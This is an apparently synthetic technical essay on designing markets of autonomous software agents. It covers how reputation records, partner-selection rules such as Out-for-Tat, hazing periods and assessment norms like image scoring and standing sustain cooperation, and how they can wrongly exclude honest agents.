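# Designing autonomous systems that sustain cooperation: reputation, partner selection and the wrongful exclusion of cooperators

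## The aim of the design and the ideas it rests on

Autonomous agents are programs that pursue a goal on someone's behalf and choose their own steps. When agents with different owners share a market or a network, each depends on others it cannot control. In game theory, an agent cooperates when it gives something up so that its partner or group gains. An agent that does this is called a cooperator, and one that takes the benefit without giving anything up is called a defector. Online marketplaces have long kept defectors in check by publishing ratings and letting buyers avoid sellers with bad ones, and designers of agent systems have borrowed the method. But agents using it can also refuse partners that would have cooperated. The designer therefore wants refusals to make cheating unprofitable while taking as little business as possible from honest agents.

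Software agents already have the tools to trade with one another, and *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) traces how those tools developed. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets a program pay for data or computation over the web in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, sets up public registries for agents' identities, their reputations and the validation of their work. ERC-8183, which followed in February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator decides whether to release it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) reports that marketplaces where agents debug software, patch it and audit its security are growing quickly, often with no central overseer.

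*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists four ways an agent can get a task done. It can do the task itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, hire an outside agent it has come to trust, or hire one it has never worked with. Reputation becomes relevant when the agent hires from outside.

### A market for tasks

Suppose software agents meet in pairs, and each has a task the other could do. An agent that does its partner's task properly loses c = 1, and the partner gains b = 3. A defector hands over worthless work and loses nothing. Either agent may refuse to deal, in which case both get nothing.

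| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the option to refuse, this is the donation game, which *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* uses as its classical example of a social dilemma. Defecting is the rational choice for each player, although both would do better if both cooperated. The game is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Taylor and Nowak (2007) define in *Transforming the Dilemma* by the ranking of four payoffs. From highest to lowest, these are the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator (here 3), mutual cooperation (2), mutual defection (0) and cooperating with a defector (−1).

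Each agent is now matched once, at random, with a partner it cannot refuse and has no information about. If a share x of the market cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x, so defectors earn 1 more whatever x is. Owners who copy whichever program earns more will therefore drive x down, even though this lowers the market's average payoff, which is 2x. Eventually every agent defects and earns 0.

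Language-model agents behave much as this arithmetic predicts. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without their reasoning mode switched on. Tewolde objects to relying on instructions to be kind, because nobody in an open market can count on every participant receiving the same moral instruction or continuing to follow it under pressure to earn more. That is a good reason to change the conditions under which agents interact rather than their goals.

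The right to refuse partners does not sustain cooperation here by itself, because an agent has no way to refuse defectors while accepting cooperators. If x is the share of cooperators in the market, an agent that intends to cooperate earns 3x − 1 on average from a random stranger and 0 from staying at home, so it should stay at home once x falls below a third.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

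One remedy is direct reciprocity, in which an agent remembers its own experience of a partner and cooperates if the partner cooperated with it. The standard example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at the first meeting and then copies whatever the partner did last. Let w be the probability that the same two agents meet again after each dealing, so the average number of dealings per pair is 1/(1 − w). Two tit-for-tat agents each earn 2 per dealing, while a defector facing tit-for-tat earns 3 from the first dealing and nothing afterwards. Cooperation can therefore persist if 2/(1 − w) is greater than 3, which means w > 1/3, or an average of more than one and a half dealings per pair. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) shows that, in general, w must exceed c/b.

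In a market of many thousands, most pairs never meet twice, so even one and a half dealings is a demanding requirement. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that even when pairs do meet again, an agent has to recall each earlier encounter correctly, and limits on memory and on the number of partners make this difficult. Software has less trouble with memory than people do, but it has just as much trouble dealing with strangers.

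In indirect reciprocity, I decide whether to cooperate with you based on what others know of you, not on my own experience. I cooperate because you cooperated with somebody else, and I expect my next partner to learn of my conduct in the same way. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes the difference between direct and indirect reciprocity as one between an individual's memories and a group's collective memory. In an agent market, the collective memory is a record, the stored evidence of an agent's past conduct. The agent's reputation is the judgement or score that others derive from that record. Because the same score can rest on very different records, Gatta and colleagues separate the level of a reputation from its maturity. A perfect score after three jobs is weaker evidence than the same score after three hundred.

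How widely must reputations be known? Let q be the probability that an agent knows its partner's reputation. Nowak's cooperators cooperate with everyone except partners whose reputation marks them as defectors, so a stranger gets the benefit of the doubt. In a market full of such agents, each earns b − c = 2 per meeting. Now put a single defector among them. With probability q its partner recognises it and gives it nothing, and with probability 1 − q it collects b = 3. Defecting fails to pay when

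b(1 − q) < b − c, which rearranges to q > c/b.

In the task market, a defector earns less than the cooperators around it if partners recognise it in more than one meeting in three. Its average payoff is 2.4 when they recognise it in one meeting out of five and 1.5 when they recognise it in every second meeting. Taylor and Nowak's formula for any Prisoner's Dilemma gives the same threshold by dividing the extra gain from cheating a cooperator (3 − 2) by the difference between the payoffs for temptation and mutual defection (3 − 0).

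This is a minimum requirement. When it is met, a market that already cooperates can resist a few defectors, but a market in which everyone defects is also stable. With Nowak's payoffs, cooperating in the task market has a higher payoff than defecting only when the share of cooperators exceeds (1 − q)/(2q). If reputations are known half the time (q = 0.5), cooperators must make up more than half of the market at the outset. If q is 0.8, they must make up more than an eighth.

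Reputation can sustain cooperation only if agents also take part in enough rounds. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998), who first derived the c/b threshold, found that the average number of rounds in an agent's life must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In their model an agent either gives or receives in a given round. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent needs more than 2 rounds if reputations are always known, more than 5 if they are known half the time, and more than 11 at q = 0.4. A market where q is only just above the c/b threshold of one in three would need agents with very long careers.

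### What the condition leaves out

The derivation assumes that a known reputation is correct, but real agents sometimes fail at tasks they meant to do, and observers sometimes misjudge what they see. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm into an action rule, which tells an agent how to treat a partner based on the partner's reputation, and an assessment rule, which turns an observed action into a better or worse reputation. The c/b condition contains only an action rule, since it assumes that defectors are already labelled. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, object that earlier models allowed for players who lack information about reputations, but not for observers who lack information when they assign them. Nowak conceded in 2006 that nobody had an exact analysis of the realistic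 case, where scores come in degrees and agents hold different opinions of the same agent.

q falls as the population grows if the number of witnesses to each interaction stays the same, so the designer cannot set it once. Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which about ten randomly chosen bystanders saw each interaction and nobody else learned of it. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population on average when it had 20 members, 47 per cent when it had 50, and 18 per cent when it had 100. A public registry removes the limit on how many members can learn of an interaction, at least for conduct that somebody reports to it.

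The condition also assumes that a defector keeps the same identity. Gatta and colleagues argue that reputation deters defection much less when an agent can easily drop an identity with a bad reputation and return under a new one, a practice called whitewashing.

Finally, the agents in these models do not choose whom they meet. Partner selection gives them that choice, including the options of refusing a partner and leaving one. In Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring, turning a partner away and cheating it are the same act. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Reputation-Based Voluntary Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats them as different. Some of its agents pay to inspect a partner and walk away from defectors for a small fixed payoff. When everyone can meet everyone, cooperation persists alongside defection if the payoff for walking away exceeds the cost of inspection.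 If it is lower, universal defection is stable. The payoffs differ from those of the task market, because a cheated cooperator in this model gets 0 and suffers no loss. Still, the result means that a designer has to consider the value of an agent's alternatives.

### Two errors and what they cost

An agent is excluded when it loses some or all chances to interact, either through repeated refusals by others or through a collective decision to bar it. A designer can make the mistake of admitting a defector or of excluding an agent that would have cooperated. The second mistake is called wrongful exclusion.

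In the task market, a cooperator that deals with a defector ends up 1 worse off than if it had refused, and the defector gains 3, which encourages defection. A cooperator that refuses another cooperator gives up 2, and so does the agent it turned away. Dealing with a partner that cooperates with probability p earns 3p − 1 on average, so a self-interested cooperator should accept anyone with p above one third. Counting the turned-away cooperator's loss as well, but not the defector's gain, lowers the break-even point to one fifth. A cooperator is therefore right to refuse an agent with p between one fifth and one third on its own account, even though the market would do better if it accepted. This range is wider if the trial leaves a record that later partners can learn from.

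Strict rules for choosing partners can deter defection but also prevent most of the deals between cooperators. Designers may still favour them, because the victim of an admitted defector complains, whereas when a cooperator is refused, the log shows only that no deal took place. Suppose each agent has a probability q = 1/2 of knowing its partner's reputation. If agents cooperate with everyone not known to be a defector, cooperators earn 2 per meeting and a lone defector earns 1.5. If agents deal only with partners they know to be good, both sides must know each other's reputation, which happens in a quarter of meetings when the two chances are independent. Cooperators then average 0.5 and the defector earns nothing. Defection is a losing strategy under both rules, but the strict rule loses three quarters of the gains from cooperation.

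### How a cooperator comes to be shut out

A newcomer has no history, or one too short to judge, so a partner that demands evidence will turn it away even if it would have cooperated. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, agents differ in how readily they assume the best of a stranger, and selection favours the more trusting wherever indirect reciprocity works at all. They compare the help an agent gives in its first round to an "entrance fee" to the club of agents in good standing. The finding is encouraging for newcomers, but the model doesn't let other agents pose as newcomers. If agents could easily take on new identities, trusting strangers would be far riskier.

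An agent's record may be wrong, or accurate but misleading. Chishti and Oyinloye observe that competence on one kind of task does not reliably transfer to another, and that the checks behind a rating range from a light automated test to a costly expert review. An agent with a poor score in security auditing may therefore lose debugging work that it would have done well. A more troubling flaw of image scoring is that an agent loses a point for refusing to help a known defector, just as it would for refusing an honest partner, and others may then refuse to help it. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that this can end cooperation even in a population with no committed defectors. If every member helps any partner whose score is zero or better, cooperation dies out when more than about 74 per cent of them start with scores below zero.

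The partner's rule may also be so strict that hardly anyone passes. In the same model, everybody starts with a score of zero, and each agent refuses to help anyone whose score is below its own minimum. If every agent requires at least 1, nobody helps first, so nobody earns the point needed to qualify for help. The outcome is the same as universal defection, even though all the agents might have been willing to reward good conduct. In a simulation of 100 agents, where help added ten times as much to the recipient's payoff as it took from the helper's, a minimum of exactly zero had displaced every other strategy after 166 generations. Zero is the strictest minimum that still allows newcomers to receive help. Nowak and Sigmund write that stricter rules fail because they are "too uncooperative".

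These kinds of exclusion all show up as deals that do not take place, but they need different remedies. A newcomer needs a chance to build a record, a misjudged agent needs a better assessment or a way to correct it, and an over-strict rule needs a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold for everyone to help newcomers would let in agents whose bad records are accurate.

The designer's choices have a natural order. The first is how agents pick, keep and leave partners, because that determines what a reputation can do for its holder. The designer then decides what to record and how to judge it, followed by how to tie the record to an agent that might prefer to start again with a clean one. The next choices are how to exclude untrustworthy agents and on what terms to admit unknown ones. Language-model agents may read reputations quite differently from the agents in mathematical models, so the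 design has to account for their habits before anyone relies on it. Testing comes last and has to include a deliberate search for cooperators that the system excluded.

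## Choosing how agents pick, keep and leave partners

Ratings do little to change behaviour unless something depends on them. *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (Capraro, Giardini and colleagues, 2018) reports three web experiments with 962 people. Cooperation rose only in the experiment where a player's rating affected whether another player would choose them. The players were US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each received 10 cents and could either keep it or give it up so that their partner received 20 cents, which is the donation game with b = 2c.

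In the first experiment, the experimenters told some players that their partner had earned one, three or five stars in an earlier test, but not what the test had measured. In fact, there had been no test. Players cooperated much less with one-star partners than with unrated partners, an effect that Capraro and colleagues put at 29 per cent. They treated partners with three or five stars the same as unrated ones.

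Another 95 players learned that their partner would see their choice and rate it. Cooperators received 4.91 stars on average and defectors 2.14, but the rated players cooperated no more than the 96 whom nobody rated. In the second experiment, 96 people learned that the organisers would select the highest-rated players for a rewarding task later. This had no significant effect on cooperation either.

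In the third experiment, everybody first played an ordinary game. Before the second game, the players learned that one person would grade their choice and that another would then pick a partner from five candidates with different grades. In one group, the number of cooperators rose from 55 to 72 out of 104 (53 to 69 per cent). In the other, whose members had also picked their own first partner from a list of star ratings, it rose from 69 to 85 out of 122 (57 to 70 per cent). Across both groups, 36 of the 102 initial defectors switched to cooperation, and only 3 of the 124 initial cooperators switched to defection.

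It is hard to say how much of the rise came from selection, because nobody played a second game without the prospect of being selected. Some players may have changed their minds just because they were playing again. On the other hand, the promised extra round never took place, and anyone who suspected it wouldn't had less reason to respond to the prospect of selection. The contrast with the second experiment is still useful to a designer. A vague future benefit from good ratings had no effect, while the prospect of a particular person choosing between candidates seems to have changed the behaviour of about a third of the defectors.

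The experiments also suggest that an agent with a middling record would do well in a market that screens out only the worst agents and badly in one where everyone picks the best. When players had to deal with whichever partner they got, a three-star partner did as well as a five-star one. When they could pick from candidates with one to five stars, 75 per cent picked the candidate with five.

### Picking the best record

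The most obvious rule is to choose the candidate with the best record. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether selfish agents would learn to use records this way without instructions. Their agents used reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually coming to prefer those that had earned more. In each round, every agent saw the last action of all the others and chose one agent as its partner. The pair then played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. Agents could not refuse a partner that had chosen them.

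The agents took a long time to learn to cooperate. They first learned to defect, and after about 2,500 episodes of training they had become good at finding cooperators to exploit. From about 5,000 episodes, more and more agents learned to play tit-for-tat, and exploitation fell. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome after about 10,000 episodes and was stable from about 15,000. When the experimenters paired the agents at random instead, they learned to defect and kept defecting.

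In the early stages, agents that always cooperated were by far the most popular partners, but they earned about the same as everyone else because many of the agents that chose them were defectors. Their earnings rose only when other agents began to punish defectors. A designer who lets agents choose partners should therefore also let the chosen agent decline.

The rule also shut out some agents that deserved to be chosen, because of the same flaw as in image scoring. Anastassacos and colleagues found that an agent playing tit-for-tat was less likely to be chosen in the round after it had punished a defector, even though the punishment helped to sustain cooperation for all. Agents that always cooperated did not have this disadvantage and earned the most in the end. The record was partly at fault because it contained one action and no context, but a rule based on choosing the best record makes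 any such flaw more harmful.

Suppose 40 clients each need one job done, 60 agents can each take one job, and 45 of the agents have perfect records. If every client picks the best record available, the other 15 agents get no work, whether they have failed one job in a hundred or half of them, and without work they cannot improve their records. An agent with no record is in the same position. Picking the best record makes sense for a single client, but when every client does it, the market will exclude many agents that would have cooperated.

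### Accepting anyone above a minimum

A client can instead set a minimum and accept any candidate that meets it. Vilone, Giardini and Paolucci (2014), in *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, simulated this rule in groups. Each member contributes either 1 or nothing to a common pot. The pot then grows by a fixed factor, and all members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. As in Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring, an agent gains a point when it contributes and loses one when it does not. It contributes if the other members' average score meets its own minimum.

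Each of roughly 200 agents started a round in exactly one group, and these members filled three quarters of each group's places. The groups then filled the rest with outsiders. When they chose outsiders at random, the population ended up less cooperative than one without this group structure. When they accepted only outsiders with a positive score, the whole population cooperated within about ten generations, even with 20 members per group. Without partner selection, cooperation in the same game declined as groups grew.

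A minimum score of 1 prevented cooperation in Nowak and Sigmund's model because nobody could earn the first point. It worked in Vilone and colleagues' model because every agent had a guaranteed place in one group, whatever its score. An agent with a score of zero could contribute there, earn a point and qualify for other groups. An agent with a bad score lost the extra places but kept its first one. If no agent in the population had a positive score, groups accepted outsiders without one. Applying the minimum only to additional places is sensible for any market meant to reward good records while staying open to agents that have yet to earn one.

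The dilemma in this simulation was mild, however. In a group of 20, an agent that contributed 1 got 0.85 back from the pot, so contributing reduced its payoff by only 0.15. If everyone contributed, each member gained 16. Access to one more group was therefore worth far more than the saving from defection, and results would probably come more slowly in a market where this difference is smaller.

### Leaving defectors and staying with cooperators

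Both of these rules require records of agents one has never met, but Out-for-Tat does not. An agent using it stays with a partner that cooperated in their last dealing and leaves one that defected. The name comes from tit-for-tat, but the agent responds to defection by leaving instead of retaliating.

To see how well this works in the task market, suppose there are no records at all. Agents without a partner enter a pool, where they meet someone at random. Two cooperators stay together for 10 dealings on average, until one of them no longer has any tasks for the other. A cooperator leaves a defector after one dealing, and two defectors also part after one. If y is the share of cooperators in the pool, a defector earns 3y per dealing. A cooperator that enters the pool has a probability y of finding a partnership worth 20 over 10 dealings, and otherwise loses 1 in a single dealing. Its average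 payoff per dealing is therefore

(20y − (1 − y)) / (10y + (1 − y)).

When half the pool cooperates, this is 1.73, compared with 1.5 for a defector. Cooperators earn more than defectors whenever y is between about 6 and 61 per cent. Above that range, defectors earn more because there are so many new cooperators to cheat. Once y exceeds two thirds, a defector earns more than 2 per dealing, more than any cooperator can earn even in a permanent partnership. The market should therefore settle at the upper end of the range, with some defectors left.

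Defectors are overrepresented in the pool because they return to it after every dealing, while cooperators spend most of their time in partnerships. When cooperators and defectors earn the same, defectors make up 39 per cent of the pool but about 9 per cent of the market. A cooperator that has just arrived or lost its partner therefore joins a group with a higher share of defectors than the market as a whole. Clients have some reason to treat an agent's availability as a bad sign, but they will also hold it against honest newcomers.

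Earlier studies had forced agents to use Out-for-Tat. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, asked whether agents would learn it on their own. Their 20 learning agents could leave a partner and get a random replacement, but could not choose who it was. Each agent knew its partner's last move, even if the partner had made it with another agent. Mutual defection dominated at first. Then Out-for-Tat spread, which allowed tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation to spread too. Nearly 80 per cent of agents were cooperating after 100,000 episodes, and the level settled at about 85 per cent in longer runs.

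The agents learned whom to leave well before they learned to cooperate. Leung and Turrini explain that an agent benefits from staying with a cooperator whatever it intends to do itself, and that in their model it loses nothing by leaving a defector. Retaliating against a defector may hurt the agent that retaliates. Late in training, mostly the remaining defectors chose to change partners. A system that logs departures could treat frequent leaving as a warning sign, although a cooperator that has bad luck with its partners will also leave often.

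Agents have less reason to leave a partner when the alternatives are bad. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, placed 1,000 agents on a network with an average of 30 neighbours each. The agents learned when to cut a link, and copied the behaviour of neighbours that earned more. Out-for-Tat soon became the most common rule for cutting links. But where defection took over, some agents went back to keeping every partner, because a replacement would probably defect as well. Full cooperation required agents to change links quickly relative to how fast they copied one another.

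Cooperation fell again when the experimenters imposed Out-for-Tat on everybody and made link changes very fast. Defectors lost all their links to cooperators and, because the model did not let an agent cut its last link, ended up in isolated pairs where each could copy only the other defector. A designer who expects some defectors to reform has to leave them some contact with cooperators.

### How little information is enough

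The 2024 agents still knew how a new partner had behaved towards others. Two studies from 2026 remove most or all of this knowledge. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, agents again chose their partners, but at first they could remember only what others had done to them personally. With 30 agents, exploitation became the most common outcome. Letting both partners learn from each choice of partner, instead of only the agent that chose, raised mutual cooperation, but only from below 20 per cent to above 40 per cent.

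After the experimenters let one random bystander see each game, more than 90 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents, the figure fell to about 85 per cent, but a second witness raised it above 90 again. Nowak and Sigmund's populations needed about ten witnesses per interaction and still did badly with 50 members. The models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but choosing partners probably reduces how much information a market needs, because agents with little information can still go to a cooperator they know.

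The extra information also made agents less cautious about choosing partners. They chose an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 when they had only their own memories. Agents without outside information tended to return to a partner they knew, and did worse when that partner changed its behaviour. This caution shuts out unfamiliar cooperators just as a refusal would, so better records can reduce wrongful exclusion as well as expose defectors.

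In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), 20 agents knew nothing about a new partner, but after every dealing either partner could leave for a random replacement. Agents could behave differently in their first dealing with a partner than in later ones. The payoffs were 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated.

Within about 100 episodes, the agents had learned to defect against every stranger and to stay with that partner after the initial mutual defection. Much later, they learned to leave partners that kept defecting, and then to cooperate from the second interaction onwards, either unconditionally or by playing tit-for-tat. Cooperation reached about 75 per cent after five million episodes. Game theorists call the opening phase of mutual defection a hazing period.

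This seems to contradict the finding that personal experience is not enough. The results probably differ because the agents had different options. In the observer study, an agent could not refuse a partner that had chosen it, and it could not treat a first meeting differently from later ones. In *Defection at First Sight*, an agent could leave after one interaction, and it could make every new relationship begin with a loss.

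### How a hazing period works and who pays for it

The loss at the start deters cheating. In the task market with Out-for-Tat, a roaming defector earned all its income from first dealings with cooperators. Suppose instead that cooperators defect in every first dealing and cooperate from the second onwards. A defector then earns nothing from a first dealing. If it stays for the second, it can cheat its partner and gain 3, but the partner then leaves and the defector has to start again with somebody new, so it averages at most 1.5 per dealing. Two cooperators who stay together for 10 dealings each earn 0 once and 2 nine times, an average of 1.8 per dealing, so cheating earns less than cooperating even in a market full of cooperators.

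Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, work out how long the opening has to be when agents are very patient. They assume that two agents follow a planned sequence of moves and start again from the beginning if their moves ever differ. Let T be the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. A cheat that sits through k opening defections and then cheats earns kP + T over k + 1 rounds. Honest partners earn R in each round once the opening is over. Cheating fails to pay when

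(kP + T)/(k + 1) < R, which rearranges to k > (T − R)/(R − P).

In the task market the right-hand side is (3 − 2)/(2 − 0), or one half, so one opening defection is enough. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 it is exactly 1, so cheats and honest partners would do equally well after one opening defection, and two are needed. When the learning agents in *Defection at First Sight* had separate strategies for first, second and later dealings, most defected twice and then cooperated, which is consistent with this. With only two strategies, they cooperated after one defection, which the restart model rules out. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the agents' freedom to choose when to leave a partner.

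A longer opening wastes more of the gains from cooperation. In the simulations, mutual cooperation reached only about 60 per cent when agents had three strategies instead of two, even after ten million episodes. In their mathematical analysis, Russell and colleagues find that shorter, better sequences can be stable, but that populations are more likely to end up with a longer hazing period than they need because more starting conditions lead to one, so agents left to work out their own precautions may well settle on excessive ones.

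In the task market, one opening defection deprives each partner of 2, which is a tenth of what they could have earned over 10 dealings but half of what they could have earned over two dealings. Hazing therefore works poorly in a market of short jobs, which is also where agents most need protection from strangers.

A cooperative stranger that doesn't know the custom does worse. It does its partner's task properly in the first dealing and gets worthless work in return, so it starts at −1 instead of 0. If the partner stays and cooperates from then on, the stranger still averages 1.7 over 10 dealings. But some of the agents in *Defection at First Sight* learned the reverse of Out-for-Tat for first meetings. They left a partner because it had cooperated, keeping the gain and moving on to somebody who didn't know what they had done. Even the most cooperative agent in the market, if it keeps meeting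 such agents as a stranger, loses 1 every time and never reaches the cooperative phase.

The hazing period is a form of dues, the poor treatment or payment that a newcomer must accept before others treat it as an established member. Without records, every agent faces another period of defection whenever it changes partners, which also keeps agents in mediocre partnerships. If records follow agents from one partner to the next, established cooperators can skip the hazing period and only agents without a record have to go through it. This reduces the total losses from hazing, but newcomers bear all of those that remain.

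These simulations used closed populations of 20 agents, so they cannot show how a steady stream of newcomers would fare. Unlike language-model agents, the simulated agents also started with no habits of their own. The simulations do show that a hazing period can emerge without anyone designing it, so an operator should check what happens in first dealings even when established partners cooperate reliably.

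### How strict to be when a task needs only some cooperators

In the task market, a defecting partner always causes a loss, but many group tasks succeed as long as enough members do their part. Suppose eight agents are to check a large body of code, and four honest reviews are enough to find the faults. If the other four agents defected, they would benefit without working, but the group would still find the faults. An agent that refuses to work with any defector would miss many groups that would have succeeded.

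Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2020), in *Picky losers and carefree winners prevail in collective risk dilemmas with partner selection*, studied how selective cooperators should be about their partners. In a collective risk dilemma, members decide whether to contribute to a common goal, and all of them risk a loss if too few contribute. In their study, a strict cooperator joins only groups of cooperators, while a soft cooperator works with anybody. An outcome-based cooperator avoids defectors only after a failure.

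Strictness is very costly when groups form at random. Take a market of 100 agents, 50 of them cooperators, and draw groups of eight. A strict cooperator needs all seven other members to be cooperators, and there are 49 left among the 99 other agents. The probability is

(49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) × (46/96) × (45/95) × (44/94) × (43/93) ≈ 0.006.

That is about 0.6 per cent, or one draw in 173. If the task needs four cooperators, as in the code review, the possible draws look like this:

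| Cooperators among the other seven | Share of draws | Result if the agent joins and cooperates | Strict cooperator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 22.6% | Failure | Refuse |
| 3 | 28.5% | Success, but only because it joined | Refuse |
| 4 to 6 | 48.3% | Success | Refuse |
| 7 | 0.6% | Success | Join |

The group would succeed in 77.4 per cent of draws, but the strict agent takes part in hardly any of these successes. Although it objects only to defectors, its refusals also hurt the other cooperators in the groups it turns down, who number 3.4 on average. In more than a quarter of all draws there are exactly three other cooperators, and the group will fail unless another cooperator takes the empty place.

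Santos and colleagues found that outcome-based cooperators had an evolutionary advantage, meaning that their strategy tended to spread as agents copied what had worked for others. The strategy balanced strictness and softness well, and computer simulations with a larger set of strategies supported this. It probably succeeds because it puts more pressure on defectors when they do more harm. While most groups succeed, cooperators keep working and tolerate a few free riders. As defectors become more common, more groups fail, more cooperators become choosy, and defectors find it harder to join a group that will succeed.

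A designer who adopts the rule has to decide how long an agent should stay choosy after a failure. The agent could leave the group that failed but remain willing to join any other. In the example, it then stays with about 77 per cent of the groups it tries. Alternatively, after one failure it could refuse every group containing a defector until it has another success. It would then have to wait for an all-cooperator group, which takes 173 draws on average, so a single failure would make it a strict cooperator for most of its career. The first version is much safer in a market with many defectors, though the second might work where defectors are rare.

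People seem to choose partners in a similar way. In the first of two human studies that Santos and colleagues discuss, 70 participants each played in a team with two robots, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. The experimenters controlled whether the team won or lost. Participants who lost preferred the cooperative robot as a future partner, while those who won showed no such preference. In the second study, an online experiment with artificial partners, participants were more likely to accept a group containing one defector if they had won their previous game. Neither study shows that people who chose this way earned more as a result, so that claim rests on the model.

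The advantage of the outcome-based rule depends on the task. The rule makes sense where surplus defectors do little damage and a failure shows that there were too many of them. In the task market, one defector is enough to spoil a deal, so an agent that waits for a failure has already suffered the loss. A group of eight cooperators may also fail because the task was too hard, and an agent that blames its partners will leave partners it should have kept.

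The model also assumes that agents can usually identify the defectors in a group. If they can, and they also know how many cooperators the task needs, they could follow a more precise rule than either of those in the study and refuse only the groups that would fail even with their help. In the example, an agent would join whenever at least three of the other seven members are cooperators. This rule would not discourage free riders in the groups it accepts.

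Mistaken labels do the most damage to strict cooperators. Suppose every agent in the market cooperates, but the record wrongly marks each one as a defector with a probability of 5 per cent. The probability that all seven of a strict agent's prospective partners look like cooperators is then 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent, so the agent will wrongly refuse about 30 per cent of groups. If the error rate is 10 per cent, it will refuse more than half.

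## Deciding what is recorded and how conduct is judged

The share of wrong labels in a market can be much higher than the share of wrong judgements. If observers misread one job in twenty, the share of cooperators with a bad reputation may be one in twenty or one in two. Much of the difference comes from the assessment rule.

### Judging a refusal by its context

Image scoring counts an agent's good and bad acts, and in its simplest form only the latest act matters. Standing also takes the partner's reputation into account, so an agent can refuse a partner with a bad reputation without harming its own. Stern judging also treats helping such a partner as bad. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares these rules with shunning, under which an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whether or not it helps.

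| Rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, share one record and all start in good standing. Each helps any partner in good standing and refuses all others. A does a job properly, but a faulty test reports the result as worthless, so the record lists A as bad. A then asks B for help, B asks C, and C asks D.

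| Event | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The test misreads A's work | A becomes bad | A becomes bad |
| A asks B for help | B refuses and becomes bad | B refuses and stays good |
| B asks C for help | C refuses and becomes bad | C helps and stays good |
| C asks D for help | D refuses and becomes bad | D helps and stays good |

Under image scoring, all four cooperators end up with bad reputations, although none has cheated anybody. With b = 3 and c = 1, each refusal forgoes a net benefit of 2, so one faulty test loses the market 6. Under standing, the loss is 2, and A can restore its reputation by helping a partner in good standing. Every agent in these models regularly gets a turn to help, but A may never get one in a market where clients won't hire agents with bad records.

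The damage under image scoring does not stop at D. Suppose everyone in a large market helps good partners and refuses bad ones, and each judgement is wrong with probability e. Let g be the share of agents in good standing. An agent comes out of its next encounter with a good reputation if its partner was good and the judgement is right, or if its partner was bad and the judgement is wrong. The share therefore settles where

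g = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e, which gives g = 1/2.

Half the market ends up with a bad reputation however rare the errors are, and rarer errors only delay this. If e is 5 per cent and everyone starts with a good reputation, 67 per cent still have one after each agent has been judged ten times. Under the standing or stern judging rules, agents that follow this policy always do what the rule requires, so only those whose latest judgement was wrong have a bad reputation. With the same e, 95 per cent of the market has a good reputation at any time.

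Image scoring also discourages agents from refusing to help defectors, because each refusal harms the refuser's reputation. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, image scoring did not keep cooperation stable in later models where agents sometimes failed to give help they intended to give.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for rules that do, and found eight, called the leading eight. In all of them, helping a good partner is good and refusing to help one is bad. They differ in how they judge the treatment of bad partners. Standing and stern judging are among the eight, while image scoring and shunning are not. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that all eight can sustain cooperation when reputations are almost always known, provided the weight agents give to future payoffs exceeds c/b, which is one third in the task market.

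Standing and stern judging have the same effect in the four-agent example because nobody helps A. But suppose B knows that the test was faulty and helps A. B would keep its good standing under the standing rule but lose it under stern judging, and C would then refuse B. Stern judging puts more pressure on defectors because it also penalises agents that help them. For the same reason, it penalises an agent that helps a wrongly marked cooperator.

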